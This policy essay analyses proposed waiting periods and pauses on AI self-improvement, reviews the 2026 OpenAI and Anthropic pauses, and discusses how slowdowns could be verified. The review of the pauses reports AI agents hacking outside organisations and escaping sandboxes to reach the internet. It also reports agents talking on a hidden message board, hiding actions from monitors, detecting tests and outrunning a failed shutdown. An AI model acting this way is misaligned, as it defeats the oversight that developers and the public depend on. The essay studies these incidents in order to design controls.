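The following figures illustrate how a wait works and are not a forecast. Suppose each new model takes as much research as people could do in six months without AI. Each model makes research twice as fast as the one before, and ideas do not get harder to find. People may keep using older models during a wait. Assume also that training takes no time and that a month has 30 days.

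With no wait, people build Model 1 in six months. With its help they need three months for Model 2, then one and a half for Model 3, and so on. Model 5 arrives after 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 months, or about 11.6.

Suppose each model has to wait 75 days, or 2.5 months, before it may do capability research. The table shows the work step by step.

| Months | Best model allowed to help | Research speed | Work done, in months at human speed | Model finished |
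|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | None | 1 | 6 | Model 1 |
| 6 to 8.5 | None | 1 | 2.5 | |
| 8.5 to 10.25 | Model 1 | 2 | 3.5 | Model 2 |
| 10.25 to 12.75 | Model 1 | 2 | 5 | |
| 12.75 to 13 | Model 2 | 4 | 1 | Model 3 |
| 13 to 14.5 | Model 2 | 4 | 6 | Model 4 |
| 14.5 to 15.5 | Model 2 | 4 | 4 | |
| 15.5 to 15.75 | Model 3 | 8 | 2 | Model 5 |

Model 5 arrives after about 15.8 months, roughly four months later than with no wait. The 14-day wait is simpler to calculate because, up to Model 5, every model finishes its wait before its successor is complete. Research runs at half speed during each wait, so each 14-day wait delays progress by seven days. Four of these waits come before Model 5, so it arrives 28 days later than with no wait, after about 12.6 months.

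| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Model 2 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| Model 3 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Model 4 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Model 5 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Model 10 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 18.3 |

With no wait, the intervals between models keep halving, so infinitely many models would arrive before the end of month 12. Either wait prevents this by setting a minimum time for each trip round the loop. Toby Ord showed that with such a minimum, capability remains finite at any given time.

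But research can keep getting faster despite the wait, because older models continue to work and another joins them each time a wait ends. Under the 75-day rule, Models 6 to 10 all arrive within two and a half months of Model 5, at an average of one every two weeks. When Model 10 is finished, Model 5 is just coming out of its wait, so Models 6 to 10, which are all more capable, are still waiting. Researchers have 75 days to study each of them, but must study all five at the same time. The wait gives researchers the most time for study early on, while models are still arriving slowly.

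A rule that stopped all capability research during the wait, including work by people and older models, would limit each developer to about five models a year. In this example, Model 5 would arrive after 21.6 months and Model 10 after 34.5 months. Companies would resist this compulsory pause after every model much more than a rule that lets everyone keep working. An agency could get part of the same effect by extending the wait whenever a developer finished a second model before the first one's wait had ended, since that is a clear sign that models are arriving faster than people can examine them.

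AI safety experts told Common Dreams that Amodei's proposals would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. The illustration partly supports them, because a fixed wait delays Model 10 by about six months but doesn't prevent it. Those six months could be very valuable if a government had another measure ready, but otherwise they would only postpone the problem.

The illustration leaves out the constraints that slow the loop in practice. Of those listed in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the need to retrain new models from scratch matters most for judging the effect of the wait. A large three-month training run already works like a wait, because the unfinished model can't help anyone yet. An extra 14 days lengthens this delay by about a sixth, while 75 days nearly doubles it. The explicit wait would matter more for a developer that improved an existing model by reinforcement learning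 every few weeks and never had to retrain from scratch.

The assumption that each model doubles research speed also overstates how much the wait would delay the developer of a typical 2026 model. If a new model speeds up research by only 10% over its predecessor, going without it for 14 days sets the developer back a little over one day, and going without it for 75 days sets them back about a week. The setback grows with the speedup the new model provides. This is a good argument for keeping a wait in force all the time instead of starting one after a trigger, because nobody has to prove that the loop is accelerating before the rule applies, and if it isn't, the rule causes little delay.

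### Safety work, new models and small updates

The rule's exemption for safety and security work would be hard to remove. People need the waiting period to study the new model, and the model itself may be the best tool for reading its records or attacking its safeguards. But much of this work also makes models more capable. When developers stop a model from cheating on its training tasks, its successor learns more from the same tasks. Anthropic's project on weak supervisors is another example, because a method that recovers 97% of a stronger model's performance is useful to anyone who wants more capable models.

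For now, Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capability research. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* acknowledges that Amodei's essay would let an evaluator judge where the line falls, but objects that the essay doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days, log which jobs used the new model, or publish the log. The author, who works with coding agents every day, compares the rule to written instructions for such an agent. One agent ignored an instruction in capital letters and twice sent code to a shared repository. The author concluded that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws", where a hook is software that automatically blocks a forbidden action.

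Anthropic could build such a hook. According to Mynavi News, it has begun requiring that its most sensitive models be trained and used on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. The same controls could block any job that calls a waiting model without a registered safety purpose, and record the rest. An outside evaluator could check the record without learning much about research methods. This matters because Zvi Mowshowitz finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

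A log would show who used the model and for what stated purpose, but it would not settle whether borderline work counts as safety work. Under a stricter design, the developer could use the new model for any safety work, but could not use the code, data and results it produced to develop the model's successors until the wait ended. Safety staff could still use those results immediately to protect models that are already running. The developer would then gain less by calling capability research safety work, though some of the benefit would still reach the successors because people can't forget ideas they have read.

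The rule also has to define which models must wait. Anthropic's trial covers models that advance the frontier, while Amodei's law would cover models that are much more capable, but neither gives a numerical threshold. It is also unclear whether the frontier means the industry's best models or the developer's own. The day before Anthropic announced its trial, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini model, as Constantin notes. If a rival's model is ahead, Anthropic could release a model much better than its last one without advancing the industry's frontier. That model would speed up Anthropic's research just as much as if it led the industry, so the rule should compare each model with the developer's own previous models.

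Both wordings also leave out models that are cheaper to run but no more capable. Suppose a developer trains a small model that matches its best one at a tenth of the running cost. The same chips can now run ten times as many machine researchers. A definition based on how much a model would speed up research would cover this case, but it would be much harder to apply than a benchmark score, given how little METR and Anthropic's own staff could agree about AI's contribution.

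Small updates are the most obvious loophole. Suppose a law requires a model to wait if it scores at least 5 points higher than its predecessor. A developer whose models improve by 29 points a year could update monthly, gain about 2.4 points each time, and never have to wait. Comparing each update with the last model that completed a wait would close this loophole. At the same pace, the developer would then reach the 5-point threshold about every nine weeks, and with a 75-day wait it would always have at least one model waiting.

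A simpler rule would make every altered version of a model wait. Developers would then gain no advantage from updates, and nobody would have to argue over scores. But a developer that repaired a safety flaw would have to leave the flawed version in charge of its research for another 75 days. An exemption for repairs would solve that problem, but someone would again have to decide what counts as safety work. The cumulative comparison is better because it lets small repairs through while still holding back a long series of improvements.

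Anthropic counts the 14 days from the end of training, which leaves another gap because a model is usable long before then. Developers save copies during training, and a copy from late in the reinforcement learning stage may be almost as capable as the finished model. Staff could use that copy to help build its successor while training continued, possibly for weeks before the 14 days began. The rule would have to bar these unfinished copies from capability research too, and count a finished model as new once further training had improved it enough.

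### Jeremy Howard's counter-proposal

All of these definitions try to limit what a developer does with its own model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, proposed going further in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced on 10 June. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would have to agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard wrote that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. He also wanted to avoid a dangerous imbalance of power, in which the leader alone uses the best model to pull further ahead. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. He was challenging those who do want to slow it, above all Anthropic, which he then regarded as the leader.

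His rule has several advantages over the 14-day trial. It puts the burden on the company that gains most from the loop, which makes a leader's call for restraint easier to believe. It also makes first place less attractive, which could make the race less urgent. And it lasts until another company takes the lead, so nobody has to choose a number of days. Under Anthropic's rule, the company can begin using its new model for capability research on day 15, even if no outsider has tried it yet.

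But the frontier would still advance. If laboratory A has the top model, laboratory B can use it under the rule to build a better one. B then has to stop using its own model for frontier work, while A can use that model to overtake B. In the illustration above, two equally skilled laboratories taking turns would reach Model 5 after 11.6 months, the same as without the rule. The rule slows progress only when the followers lack the chips or skill to make good use of the leader's model. Constantin reports Amodei saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the slowdown would probably be small. It would be largest when one company was far ahead, which is also when Howard's worry about power is most serious.

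Howard's rule would create a separate danger by giving everyone else access to the most capable model. People who want to break into computer systems could use it, and Anthropic is already holding back new frontier models because its misuse classifiers are not good enough. Every other developer could also use it in its research agents, so more companies would be using AI to build its successors at full speed.

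The ranking is easy to manipulate as well. A model that its developer never releases or submits for testing has no rank. A company could keep its best model private, use it for research, and publish a weaker one that comes second. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October without releasing them, so a frontier company could do this without changing how it works. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover unreleased models, and somebody would have to test them inside the company.

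Part of Howard's idea would improve the waiting period without a general release. The period could start when the developer gives outside evaluators and safety researchers the finished model and enough computing power to study it, rather than when training ends. A company that wanted to use its model quickly would then have a reason to give outsiders access quickly, and the waiting period could not pass without that access.

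## Slowing down inside one company: the pauses of 2026

These levers work only if a company can stop the work when it has to. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in 2026, and those pauses are the closest thing so far to tests of a brake. Each company decided for itself when to pause and when to resume.

| Pause | What set it off | What stopped | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
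| OpenAI, reinforcement learning (summer) | The Hugging Face attack; signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs; jobs that met new security rules |
| OpenAI, largest planned run (August) | The same | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, wider pause (September) | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal tool use by the most capable models | Attacks on its own defences; customers' use of released models |
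| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Results of internal safety tests | The public release planned for October | Work on other models |
| Anthropic, training environments (summer) | Followed break-ins by its models during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Other training |
| Anthropic, next model (autumn) | No incident | Pretraining | Small-scale research; product launches |

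They also differed in length and in how much an outsider could check.

| Pause | How long it lasted | What ended it | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were ready | Nothing at the time, since OpenAI announced it afterwards |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | Until 28 August | The same | Only that OpenAI had announced the hold |
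| OpenAI, wider pause | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems | Very little; METR and Redwood had not verified separate repairs |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead | That the model did not come out |
| Anthropic, training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision | Nothing beyond its own account |
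| Anthropic, next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security | A mention in its share prospectus, without dates |

No measured speed-up in AI research caused any of these pauses. Anthropic ruled on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for acceleration, but Tech Trenches points out that the 26 October prospectus already mentioned the pretraining delay, so the ruling can't have caused it. So the pauses tested whether a company can stop, but not whether it would stop because its research was going too fast.

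### OpenAI's pauses

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from working in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the stopped jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. Stopping the jobs before reviewing them was the right order, because any dangerous ones would otherwise have kept running during the review.

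OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, which it released in September, might have reached the Critical level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. On 18 August many jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer while staff trained smaller models and tested how they behaved. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

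The September pause followed another escape, in which a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that procedure covered this run, the run should have ended about 45 minutes after the breach, two hours sooner than it did. The episode is instructive for anyone designing a brake because the company knew about the problem almost at once and still could not stop it promptly.

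OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped their use of tools inside the company. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* calls this the company's second pause in three months and links it to reports that agents collecting data on US government websites had gone beyond their tasks. Of the pauses of 2026, this one came closest to slowing the feedback loop, because a model that can't use tools can't write and run code for its successor.

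OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, the company had teams of its own AI agents do red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated from one another. The company fixed the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

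OpenAI wrote that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This modest standard allows for routes that are hard to find, and for easy ones that the monitors would notice. The monitors did notice in September, so OpenAI's assurance depends on how well the shutdown system that it improved during the pause works.

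Outside reviewers could offer little assurance that such repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review in which METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

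OpenAI took a different kind of step with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the release after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a finished product is good evidence that a company will accept a commercial loss for safety, but weak evidence that it is slowing AI development, because the model could still do research inside the company.

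### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. At the end of August it reported that it had halted cyber evaluations with outside partners and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated workplaces with tasks, tools and a grader. Pausing some of them is much less disruptive than pausing all training, but the company has to know which ones are dangerous. A configuration error like the one at OpenAI in September could let a model reach the internet from an environment that nobody considered risky.

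The delay to Anthropic's next model is the only one of these pauses that began without an accident or a bad test result. Amodei said there had not even been a credible concern about an incident. According to The Straits Times, the company reassigned staff to security and monitoring work during the delay. Anthropic says it found and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

If that work took six weeks, Anthropic fixed more than 400 issues a day. At that rate, software probably did much of the searching and many of the issues were probably minor, though the count alone doesn't prove either. Tech Trenches reports that, according to the prospectus, the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft. Outsiders would therefore learn more from the number of flaws that could have helped a thief reach the weights than from the total.

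Anthropic also held back finished models. It kept Claude Mythos from the public from February to June, and Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. By then it had separately delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

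### What a company needs in order to stop on command

A company can stop only the jobs it knows about. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had a shared message board for months during training, and that the company found out only after the Hugging Face attack. Its monitoring had focused on internal deployment and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It learned so much of this in retrospect that it can't have had a complete picture at the time.

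For each job, the list should record which model is running, what tools and networks it can reach, how many chips it uses, who is responsible for it and what else depends on it. People can't keep the list current by hand when agents start other agents. The software that assigns jobs to chips could keep it instead, and refuse to start any job unless it has a registered owner and a working stop control. Staff could then trust that a job missing from the list isn't running on the company's chips, though they would still need to watch for agents running elsewhere.

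Somebody also needs the authority to use the list. Under the August procedure, a serious alert goes to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. But the three teams could disagree, and the research team may be reluctant to stop its own run. A named person on call should be able to stop a run alone, and several people should have to agree before it restarts. The rota has to cover weekends, since the September pause began on a Sunday.

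That person will hesitate if stopping a run means losing it. Developers guard against this by regularly saving a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters and everything else needed to resume training from that point. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every hour. Stopping it at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, worth $100,000. Leaving the same chips idle for 11 days costs about $53 million. Most of the cost of a long pause therefore comes from the idle chips, and a person on call who halts the run for an hour to investigate an alarm does little damage if the alarm is false.

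Agents are harder to stop cleanly than training runs. An agent that is halfway through changing a live system may leave it broken, so each one needs safe stopping points and a person who can finish or undo its work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A company that relies on models this way would shut down most of its security work if it switched off every agent, so it has to decide in advance which ones stay on. It should use an older, better understood model for security where it can, because a fault in the newest model may be the reason for the stop.

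Drills would show whether all of this works. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during a real escape. A planned test on a harmless run might have exposed the fault earlier. A company could also cut off a whole cluster without warning its staff and count how many jobs were still running after half an hour.

A pause leaves staff and machines without their usual work, and people will push to restart if they have nothing else to do. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, cites OpenAI's statement that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. By that count, stopping all the agents would remove three-quarters of the working days, though not necessarily three-quarters of the value. The researchers would need tasks they can do without agents, such as reading the records of past runs or reviewing code that nobody has checked properly. Anthropic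 already had security work waiting when it delayed its next model, so it could move people to that work immediately.

Chips are easier to redeploy. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. If a company can switch chips from a paused training run to serving such customers, it could earn back part of the cost of the pause. The chips could also run safety tests or monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a company that monitored all its agents at this rate could run about a sixth fewer of them.

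Red-teaming is another good use for idle machines, and it can benefit many people outside the company. During the September pause, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in much of the software that runs websites. Attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February without recognising the danger, but they did not release a corrected version until OpenAI reported the flaw.

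Without instructions, though, researchers will probably use spare chips for small capability experiments, which cancel part of the delay. A company that wants its pause to slow the loop has to decide before the pause begins what researchers may run on those chips, and then record what they ran.

During a pause, a cloud provider may still charge the company for reserved chips it isn't using, and a business that was promised a new model by a certain month may claim compensation. The company can prepare by writing safety delays into its contracts as a permitted reason for late delivery and keeping enough cash to cover its longest likely pause. In the example above, 90 idle days would cost about $430 million, roughly half of one per cent of the $81 billion share offering with which Anthropic listed in November. A leading developer could afford the idle chips, so the greater harm from a pause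 is losing ground to rivals.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Its shares rose on the day it publicised the delay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause. OpenAI remains private for now, and insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, citing concerns about AI safety. Staying private removes the pressure of a daily share price, though private investors want growth too.

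### Pauses that outsiders can't see

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay happened. No outsider saw the original November date or will see training begin in January, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, ten days before its shares began trading.

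The product launches are weaker evidence than they look. Those models had already finished pretraining, so delaying the next one could not have held them up. Customers will be affected only when that next model arrives late. Tech Trenches also accepts that the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus confirms only that Anthropic chose to delay a run for more than a month. An outsider can't tell how firm the November date was, or whether the run would have been late anyway for an ordinary reason such as a chip shortage.

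The same doubt applies to OpenAI. It announced the two-week pause in August after the fact and gave no start date, so nobody could have checked while it was happening. It did publish the length of the September pause and the day training resumed, so investigators can at least compare those with the company's records.

The pauses were also short. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, 11 days of progress reduce the computing power needed for a training run by about 3%. OpenAI could have lost at most that much efficiency in September, even if all its algorithmic research had stopped, and people could continue much of that research without the paused models. Smaller runs also continued in August, and OpenAI says it used them to validate its safeguards and gather evidence about alignment before starting the large run. This is a sensible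 way to prepare for a restart, but staff can also learn from these runs how to train the large model better.

Rodriguez gives OpenAI credit for an expensive decision in August but doubts that such decisions are enough. Each company sets its own limits, evaluates its own models and can change the limits whenever it likes. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. She adds that about half the time Astra could detect that it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A pause allows time for security repairs, but it doesn't resolve the larger doubt if it ends before anyone can determine whether the model is safe.

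The companies answer part of this criticism and concede part of it. Altman said in September that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). In his view, progress will remain fast but should be slower than it could be, and safeguards such as monitoring are already a significant burden. By that standard, a short pause is not a failure, and permanent monitoring may slow OpenAI more than its 11-day pause did. Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause really did hurt the company's competitive position and that they decided on it without knowing what standards their rivals followed. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

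Altman and Brockman are probably right about what a company loses by pausing, and the loss will grow. Rodriguez explains that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but that a rival whose AI did all of its research might make several months' progress in that time. During an 11-day pause, a rival working at ten times today's pace would make as much progress as it would in 110 days now. A company is therefore least likely to stop alone when self-improvement is fastest, and it can't count on rivals to stop with it while they can't confirm that it has stopped.

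With little extra work, companies could make their pauses much easier to confirm by announcing a pause on the day it begins, listing the runs it covers, and giving an outsider the original schedule before changing it. METR would have been a suitable outsider for Anthropic, since it was still working on the company's premises in October when the prospectus disclosed the delay. An evaluator with continuing access could then compare the schedule with a record of the jobs that ran, without publishing either.

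## Checking that others have slowed down

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Outsiders can already detect some signs that a company may not have slowed down, such as a data centre that still draws full power during a pause. To verify the slowdown, they would also need to confirm that the power is going to permitted work and that the company isn't running a second data centre elsewhere.

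The more a company stands to gain by cheating, the more reliable the checks must be. Suppose a company gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if others catch it, which happens with probability p. It expects to benefit from cheating whenever (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so the checks deter cheating only if p is greater than G/(G + L). That means p has to exceed 50% if the gain equals the loss, and 90% if the gain is nine times the loss. A company that carries on in secret while its rivals pause might gain a lasting lead, so checks that catch half of all cheats would not be enough.

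### Why missiles were easier to check

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists and watch crews destroy the missiles. By the middle of 1991, the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them.

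Each side could also keep inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, built a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. The inspectors could measure and X-ray the containers leaving the plant, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart without studying either design.

The treaty took about six years to negotiate, starting with formal talks in 1981. But the first American and Soviet limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote observation, and inspectors didn't reach the factory gate until 16 years later. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The inspections worked well but ended before the treaty did, so a brake on AI development needs checks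 that continue for as long as the brake is on.

The treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so a single missile in the wrong place was proof of a violation. A slowdown would leave the chips running, and the same chips can train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or test a model's safety. These uses look the same from outside. A developer can also move a computing job from one building to another.

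### A large run and a small experiment

Suppose a developer wants to hide a training run of 10^26 operations, and each of its chips delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run needs 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11, chip-seconds. To finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the developer needs about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the run draws about 45 megawatts, enough to power more than 30,000 American homes.

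The developer could divide the run among ten sites, each with 3,200 chips and a load of 4.5 megawatts. Each site would be easier to disguise, but slow links between the sites would delay training. The developer could also use a single site of 3,200 chips, but the run would take 900 days, which is too long to be much use for overtaking a rival. Better algorithms would help the developer more. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same result will need only about 10,700 chips a year from now.

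An experiment a thousand times smaller, at 10^23 operations, needs only about 32 chips for the same 90 days. These fit into four ordinary AI servers and draw about 45 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars, so no satellite would find them.

A company with a large data centre wouldn't need to hide such experiments. A thousand of them together use 32,000 chips, as many as the one large run, and they could all take place in a building that everybody knows about. The building would use about the same amount of power if the chips were serving customers instead. So although large runs are fairly visible, most of the research that drives self-improvement is not.

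### Counting chips and watching buildings

A chip registry would record who bought each advanced AI chip and where it is. Inspectors could use it to check whether a developer owns enough chips for a large run and to find out which buildings to visit. Manufacturers already have sales records, but governments have not combined them into an international registry. Smuggling, resale and shell companies would leave gaps. If a registry was meant to cover three million chips but missed 1% of them, those 30,000 chips would be almost enough for the run in the example.

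Ownership also doesn't show who is using a chip, because a developer can rent computing power in another country. For this reason, Amodei wants the United States to cut off China's remote access to data centres as well as chip shipments to China, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A registry would need to include rental records to be much use in checking a slowdown.

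Satellite images and electricity records can reveal large undeclared data centres. Both are available now, and satellites work without the owner's cooperation. But they show only that a building has power and cooling, so an ordinary cloud data centre can look much like one that trains AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

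Inspectors at a data centre can count the chips, see how cables connect them and install meters. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections could often take their place. Inspection therefore needs less new technology than the alternatives, but it requires the host's consent. Inspectors also can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them, and the operator can stop a forbidden job when inspectors arrive and restart it after they leave.

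### Recording what the chips compute

To find out what happens on the chips between visits, verifiers need records that the operator can't easily falsify. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND research institute, interviewed 18 experts about how to obtain such records without exposing models, data or code. They divide the job into checking that the declared uses of computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses.

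One approach uses security features in the chips to keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis. This could give the most detailed information, and some of the features are already common. But the parties would have to trust whoever made the chips and might have to replace insecure chips.

Verifiers could also attach devices that copy the data passing between chips, and check whether it matches what the operator claims to be running. All the chips in a large training run have to exchange data frequently, whereas chips running a thousand separate experiments exchange data only within the small group assigned to each experiment. So the devices could distinguish the two cases in the example, which a power meter can't. Engineers could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware around the chips.

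A further approach combines power sensors with partial repetition of the work:

1. The operator records each declared training run, including copies of the model saved along the way.
2. The verifiers choose some stretches of the run at random and repeat them on a cluster that both sides trust, starting from one saved copy and checking that they arrive at the next.
3. They add up the computing power that all the declared jobs required.
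4. They compare this with the total that the power readings imply. If the building did more work than the operator declared, some of its jobs are missing from the record.

Repeating an operator's calculations to check them could also work with existing chips, but an operator might invent code or data that passes the test. Honest operators could also have trouble passing, because chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation.

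Baker and colleagues think that each of these approaches could eventually verify compliance on its own, but that operators could probably evade all of them until researchers make substantial progress. They suggest pilot projects and teams that try to defeat the equipment. They also point out that refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation of an agreement, as it can in nuclear inspections. This rule would help a brake work, because without it, a company that had ignored the brake would do better to lose its records than to hand them over.

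Their paper deliberately covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. The experiment with 32 chips is far below that scale. The same equipment might show that a company had run a certain model in a declared data centre, which would help to check a waiting period. But it would not show whether the model was looking for a security flaw or a better way to train its successor. Finding that out requires knowing what the company's staff and agents were trying to do.

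### Staff who report violations

Employees often know whether their employer has slowed down. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but can't say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. The effectiveness of staff interviews is also uncertain, because they work only if interviewers can tell when people are lying.

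Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 200 people know, but less than 10% if only ten do. A company that hands its research over to AI agents needs fewer people to carry out a secret project, so whistleblowing becomes less reliable as the feedback loop gets stronger.

Checking also depends on whether employees think they can speak safely. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe that OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni also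 said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right about that, the dismissals have made employees less likely to speak up, whatever OpenAI's reason for them.

A law or an agreement could name the evaluators whom staff may contact and list what staff may tell them without permission. Employees who contacted those evaluators would then not have to guess whether the company would call the disclosure a leak.

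### The promise of embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, without waiting for somebody to come forward. They would also report incidents and help assess both the company's training process and its finished models. Amodei proposed them in September 2026 and called them "the key step for *verifiability*" of any commitment to slow down. He cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank alongside its staff.

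Anthropic committed itself to this immediately. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports Amodei as saying that the evaluators would stay permanently, have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, and publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. He also admitted that the company's own long reports were not enough, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball, 2026).

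The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, then signed a public letter from evaluators, which set out as minimum conditions that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation.

*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

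### What access evaluators have so far

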